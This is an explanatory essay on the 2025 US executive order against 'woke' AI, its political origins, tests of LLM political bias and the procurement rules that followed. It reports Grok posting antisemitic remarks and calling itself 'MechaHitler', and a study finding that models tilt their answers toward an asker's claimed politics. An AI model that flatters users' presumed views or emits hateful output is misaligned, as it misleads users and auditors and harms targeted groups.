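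People involved in the order have given better evidence, though they have an interest in the story. Sacks connected the order to years of discussion on the show, and Friedberg congratulated him on "getting your EO signed". But Sacks also credited Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist outside the podcast who has fought DEI programmes at colleges and workplaces. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) reports a post on X in which Sacks said that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them Rufo was the only person to call. Rufo replied that he had also helped to identify "DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems".

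The wording of the order suggests several sources. Its list of concepts, which includes critical race theory and intersectionality, resembles Rufo's campaigns more than the hosts' discussion of Google. Elon Musk often uses "truth-seeking" to describe the mission of his chatbot Grok, as The Star noted, although the hosts had also wanted Google to become a "truth-teller". The Gemini examples were widely known by 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen, another Trump adviser, had cited the Black George Washington on a podcast in December 2024 and called such results "100% intentional". Andreessen also had a connection to the drafting, since Krishnan had worked at his firm.

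Trump might eventually have signed a similar order without any of them, because his administration was already acting against DEI in other areas. The White House summary lists this order alongside earlier measures against DEI in federal contracting, aviation, the Foreign Service and school discipline.

The podcast's clearest effect was to help bring Sacks into government. It gave him an audience and a forum for the complaint, and by his own account, Trump's appearance on the show changed Sacks's expectations about joining an administration. Once he was there, his access to Trump probably mattered more than the show did, and he kept that access after leaving the job. In May 2026 Trump postponed a different AI order after Sacks, by then the "former AI czar", passed on the industry's objections, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and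 Wendler, 2026).

### From federal purchases to state laws

By October 2025, Sacks no longer described bias as a fading problem. At the end of one episode, the hosts discussed a study with evidence that most leading models valued white people, men and Americans less than others. Sacks said he wanted to hear more about the method before drawing conclusions, but that the result would be "very concerning" if true. According to the transcript published by Speak, he then argued that the push for DEI in AI had moved from Biden's order to the states under a new name, "algorithmic discrimination". State laws use this term for cases where automated systems treat groups unequally in an unlawful or unfair way.

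Sacks's main example was Colorado. He said the state had effectively banned models from "saying something bad about a protected group", and that developers would need a "DEI layer" to comply. This misdescribes the law, which is aimed at AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, not at chatbots' opinions in general.

His concern about accuracy is stronger when applied to those decisions. Suppose a lender's model rejects more applicants from one group than from another. If the model overestimates how often members of that group default, correcting the error makes it both fairer and more accurate. If its predictions are right and default rates differ between the groups, a developer who equalises the rejection rates may have to make the predictions less accurate. Sacks treated every such law as if it required developers to sacrifice accuracy.

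The hosts agreed that states should not require ideological bias, but they disagreed about what to do about biased models. Palihapitiya wanted federal regulation so that companies would not face 50 sets of rules. Friedberg preferred to leave the matter to consumers and warned against giving any regulator power over it. "What you consider bias, someone else might consider fact," he said, adding that each party would use such power when in office. Sacks doubted that the market could correct dominant companies, but stressed that the administration had so far only restricted its own purchases.

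That changed within two months. Congress declined to include a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill. On 5 December, *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reported that Trump was expected to act by executive order instead. A leaked earlier draft would have given Sacks "immense influence" over the policy, and some of the opposition to him came from the right.

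Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It singled out Colorado's law and repeated the core of Sacks's argument, that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. The July order had set conditions only for companies that wanted to sell LLMs to the government, whereas this one targeted the states. It required the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome ones, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs. The department had to consult Sacks on the list.

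## Can a government define, test and buy a politically neutral AI model?

An agency enforcing the July 2025 order has to decide whether a model is neutral, but the order contains no test for this. Researchers and AI companies have built several tests. Most tests that ask models for opinions find a left-leaning slant, but the size and sometimes the direction of the slant depend on how the tester asks.

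### Three tests from 2025

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to assess the answers that 24 LLMs from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI. They perceived the least in the models of Google, whose Gemini model had prompted the argument a year earlier. Google's average rating was close enough to neutral that the difference could be chance.

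One of the questions was whether to keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer favored abolishing it and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less biased and trusted them more. But Hall warned that people may see an inaccurate answer as neutral and an accurate one as slanted. This complicates the order's demand for both truth and neutrality.

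OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks whether the answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, states political opinions as the tested model's own, covers only one side or refuses without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angrily liberal questions produced more biased answers than angrily conservative ones did.

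OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of how it handles political ones. OpenAI wrote the standard itself and used GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, as the grader.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same kind of request from opposite political sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. However, Claude ran with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

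### From a pair of prompts to a score

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains the scoring illustrated below. Anthropic's own example concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, but the requests and probabilities here are invented to show the arithmetic.

1. The tester asks a model to argue that the Democrats' healthcare policy is better. In a separate conversation, the tester asks it to argue the same for the Republicans' policy.
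2. The model writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and chooses between three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The test uses the probability that this grader assigns to "similarly helpful". Suppose it assigns 0.70 to the first answer being better, 0.05 to the second and 0.25 to "similarly helpful".
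4. A pair passes if "similarly helpful" gets more than 0.5, so this one fails. If the model had made an equally full case for the Republicans, the figure might have been 0.80, and the pair would have passed.
5. The model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. A score of 94% means that about 1,269 of the 1,350 pairs passed and 81 failed.

The final percentage doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that failed 81 pairs by favouring Democrats every time would score the same as one whose failures were evenly split. So Llama 4's 66% shows uneven treatment but not a left slant. The test also rewards equal help for both positions even where the evidence favours one.

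Test results can also depend on which model grades the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, but most pairs of answers were even-handed, which makes high agreement easy to reach. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them.

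### Newer models, conflicting results

Anthropic repeated its test on newer models, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Outside testers got less favorable results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test that put political questions to several models. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of answers and both sides in the rest. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right. But the Post limited answers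 to 30 words, which left little room for a second side.

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Excluding refusals, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, counted 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok, out of 1,437 answers each. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of 479 races. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps also refused the original question. Convovo therefore measured how the models respond when developers connect to them directly and push for a name, which is not how most voters use them.

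Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot set-ups from Anthropic, Google and Mistral score 40 actions of the last four administrations from -5 to +5 for their long-term effect on Americans. The average was +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, -0.67 for Trump's first term and -2.95 for his second. All five ranked the administrations in the same order. Their agreement could reflect a shared slant or a shared reading of the evidence, and it does not establish which. Claude Opus 5 also helped choose the actions.

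Other studies found models near the centre. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found them closest to the left-wing parties. But when he gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote, they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right.

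### Why the methods disagree

The tests measure different things. A forced-choice quiz measures which opinion a model gives when it has to pick one. User ratings measure how readers perceive an answer, and matched requests measure whether a model helps both sides equally well. A model can lean left on the quiz and still write equally good speeches for both parties.

Grok's results vary the most. Respondents in the Stanford study rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, Anthropic found Grok 4 almost perfectly even-handed, and Grok 4.7's answers in Convovo's test resembled a Republican's. Some of this variation comes from testing different versions. But in the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model and still leaned left more often than right. In Barmettler's referendums, Grok voted yes only three times out of 48 and rejected progressive and conservative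 proposals at about the same rate, so a test that used only progressive proposals would have made it look right-wing.

An agency could also pass or fail the same model depending on one opening sentence about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers far less, apparently because the models already assumed that the asker wanted a Democratic answer.

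A score in the centre also needs careful interpretation. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave eight small open models the Political Compass, a well-known quiz, in 300 variations of wording, language and answer format. Most models leaned left and libertarian, but their scores shifted considerably across the variations. In this design, a model that answers at random also scores in the exact centre, so it could be mistaken for a moderate one.

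Matched requests are probably the most useful of these methods for a government buyer, because agencies mostly need models to summarise, draft and analyse, and rarely need to know which candidate a model picks when asked. The buyer would have to check accuracy separately and report which side each failure favoured.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no test could certify a fully neutral model, because there is no such thing. Moderation is itself a political position, staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger, and people disagree about what counts as neutral. Developers also choose the training data and the people who rate answers, and an LLM's randomness means that a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

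They think developers can still approximate neutrality, and they list eight ways to do it. A model can refuse a political question, answer a related but safer one, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. A developer can make a model treat every user alike, match it to each user's politics, or disclose the slant of the whole system. Finally, the market can offer many models with different slants. Each approach has drawbacks. For instance, refusals frustrate people, and presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

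The argument rules out requiring perfect neutrality in a contract, but not requiring disclosure or equal treatment of matched requests. The order mixes these approaches by calling for a "nonpartisan" tool but also letting a developer build in a political judgment if users can readily see it.

### What vendors have to show

The budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order on 11 December 2025, three weeks after its deadline. The memo, M-26-04, is Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It restates the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". It sets no maximum level of slant and names no required test. Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

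- an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. If an agency wants more, it may ask for system prompts, details of content filters, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts, and any changes made to comply with non-federal government rules, which would include a state law such as Colorado's.

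Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Under the memo, they should treat the disclosure terms as essential to a contract, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them anyway. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. For image generators, the kind of system that failed at Google in 2024, agencies need only use the memo as a guide to which documents to request, "where practicable".

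Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely examines existing contracts. Agencies should amend those contracts where they can, before extending them at the latest. Self-evaluation is a weakness, since the 2025 tests show that results depend heavily on who designs the questions and picks the grader. But the memo does not stop an agency from running its own tests.

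The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote a standard AI contract clause and revised it over two rounds of public comment. The version it issued around the start of October 2026 became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, while formal rulemaking continued. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reported that GSA had removed the list of Unbiased AI Principles and most mentions of the term. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. If asked, they must also hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

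According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo and three templates. One helps officials choose how much disclosure to require, another sets out what bidders should submit, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Each part of the department must comply with the White House's directives but may adapt the wording to the risk of its purchase, so two offices could set quite different requirements for the same model.

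### Objections to the rules

Several critics object that vendors cannot tell what the rules forbid. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared it could become a pretext for rejecting vendors. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" and greeted its removal with "Hallelujah".

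A flexible standard has advantages. M-26-04 notes that truth-seeking matters more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and a single numerical limit would suit few purchases. "Reasonable efforts" also concerns how a vendor behaves, so one bad answer should not breach the contract. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for "political weaponization", although an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The right to test for ideological content would be much easier to defend if GSA published the test.

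The other legal worry, which Friedberg raised on the podcast, is government pressure on private speech. The government answers that it may choose what it buys, which is a strong argument when it applies only to the government's own purchases. An agency that needs impartial summaries can reject a model that writes partisan ones, just as it could reject a partisan consultant. The argument is weaker when the government sets conditions that reach beyond the purchase. The Supreme Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, a 2013 case about funding for work against HIV, that the government could not make groups adopt its views as their own in return for money. That case concerned grants, not software, but a demand that a company change its public chatbot to keep a federal contract would raise a similar problem. The order makes no such demand,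 though Sacks meant it partly as a warning to the industry.

It is hard to tell whether companies have changed their models in response. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had been publishing bias assessments since February 2025, before the order. Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that all except Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

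Critics also say that the order replaces one political judgment with another. It names DEI as a dogma but no dogma of the right. Hall wrote in freesystems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. A defender could reply that voters elected Trump to make such choices, which would justify a policy against DEI but not calling the policy neutral. OMB and GSA seem to have recognized the problem, since both removed some of the most partisan or contested wording. A later administration could still use the remaining wording against different ideas.

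### Grok and Anthropic

In July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) lists the "MechaHitler" episode alongside Gemini's female popes as an example of political bias. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that told the model, among other things, not to worry about offending the politically correct. Within a week of the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September, GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency.

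Neither deal broke the order's contract rules, which applied only to contracts signed after OMB's guidance in December. xAI had also removed the instructions, and the order gives vendors time to correct a fault. But Grok's posts were a clearer case of a developer's instructions producing ideological output than anything known about Gemini. The order's examples do not include Grok, which suggests its drafters were looking for bias in only one direction.

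In the Anthropic case, officials used the word "woke" in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over the model's political neutrality. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a radical-left, "woke" company and told agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

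The dispute was about how the military could use the model, not whether its answers were slanted. The Unbiased AI Principles cover a model's answers. M-26-04 has vendors disclose limits on use in an acceptable use policy, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. A Pentagon official might still say that such limits impose the company's values on the user, and a buyer is free to prefer a vendor without them.

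Anthropic therefore lost federal business amid accusations of being "woke", but not for breaking the principles. As of early December 2026, no public record shows any vendor losing a contract under the order. The GSA clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks by then, and an agency could quietly pass over a bidder without ending a contract.
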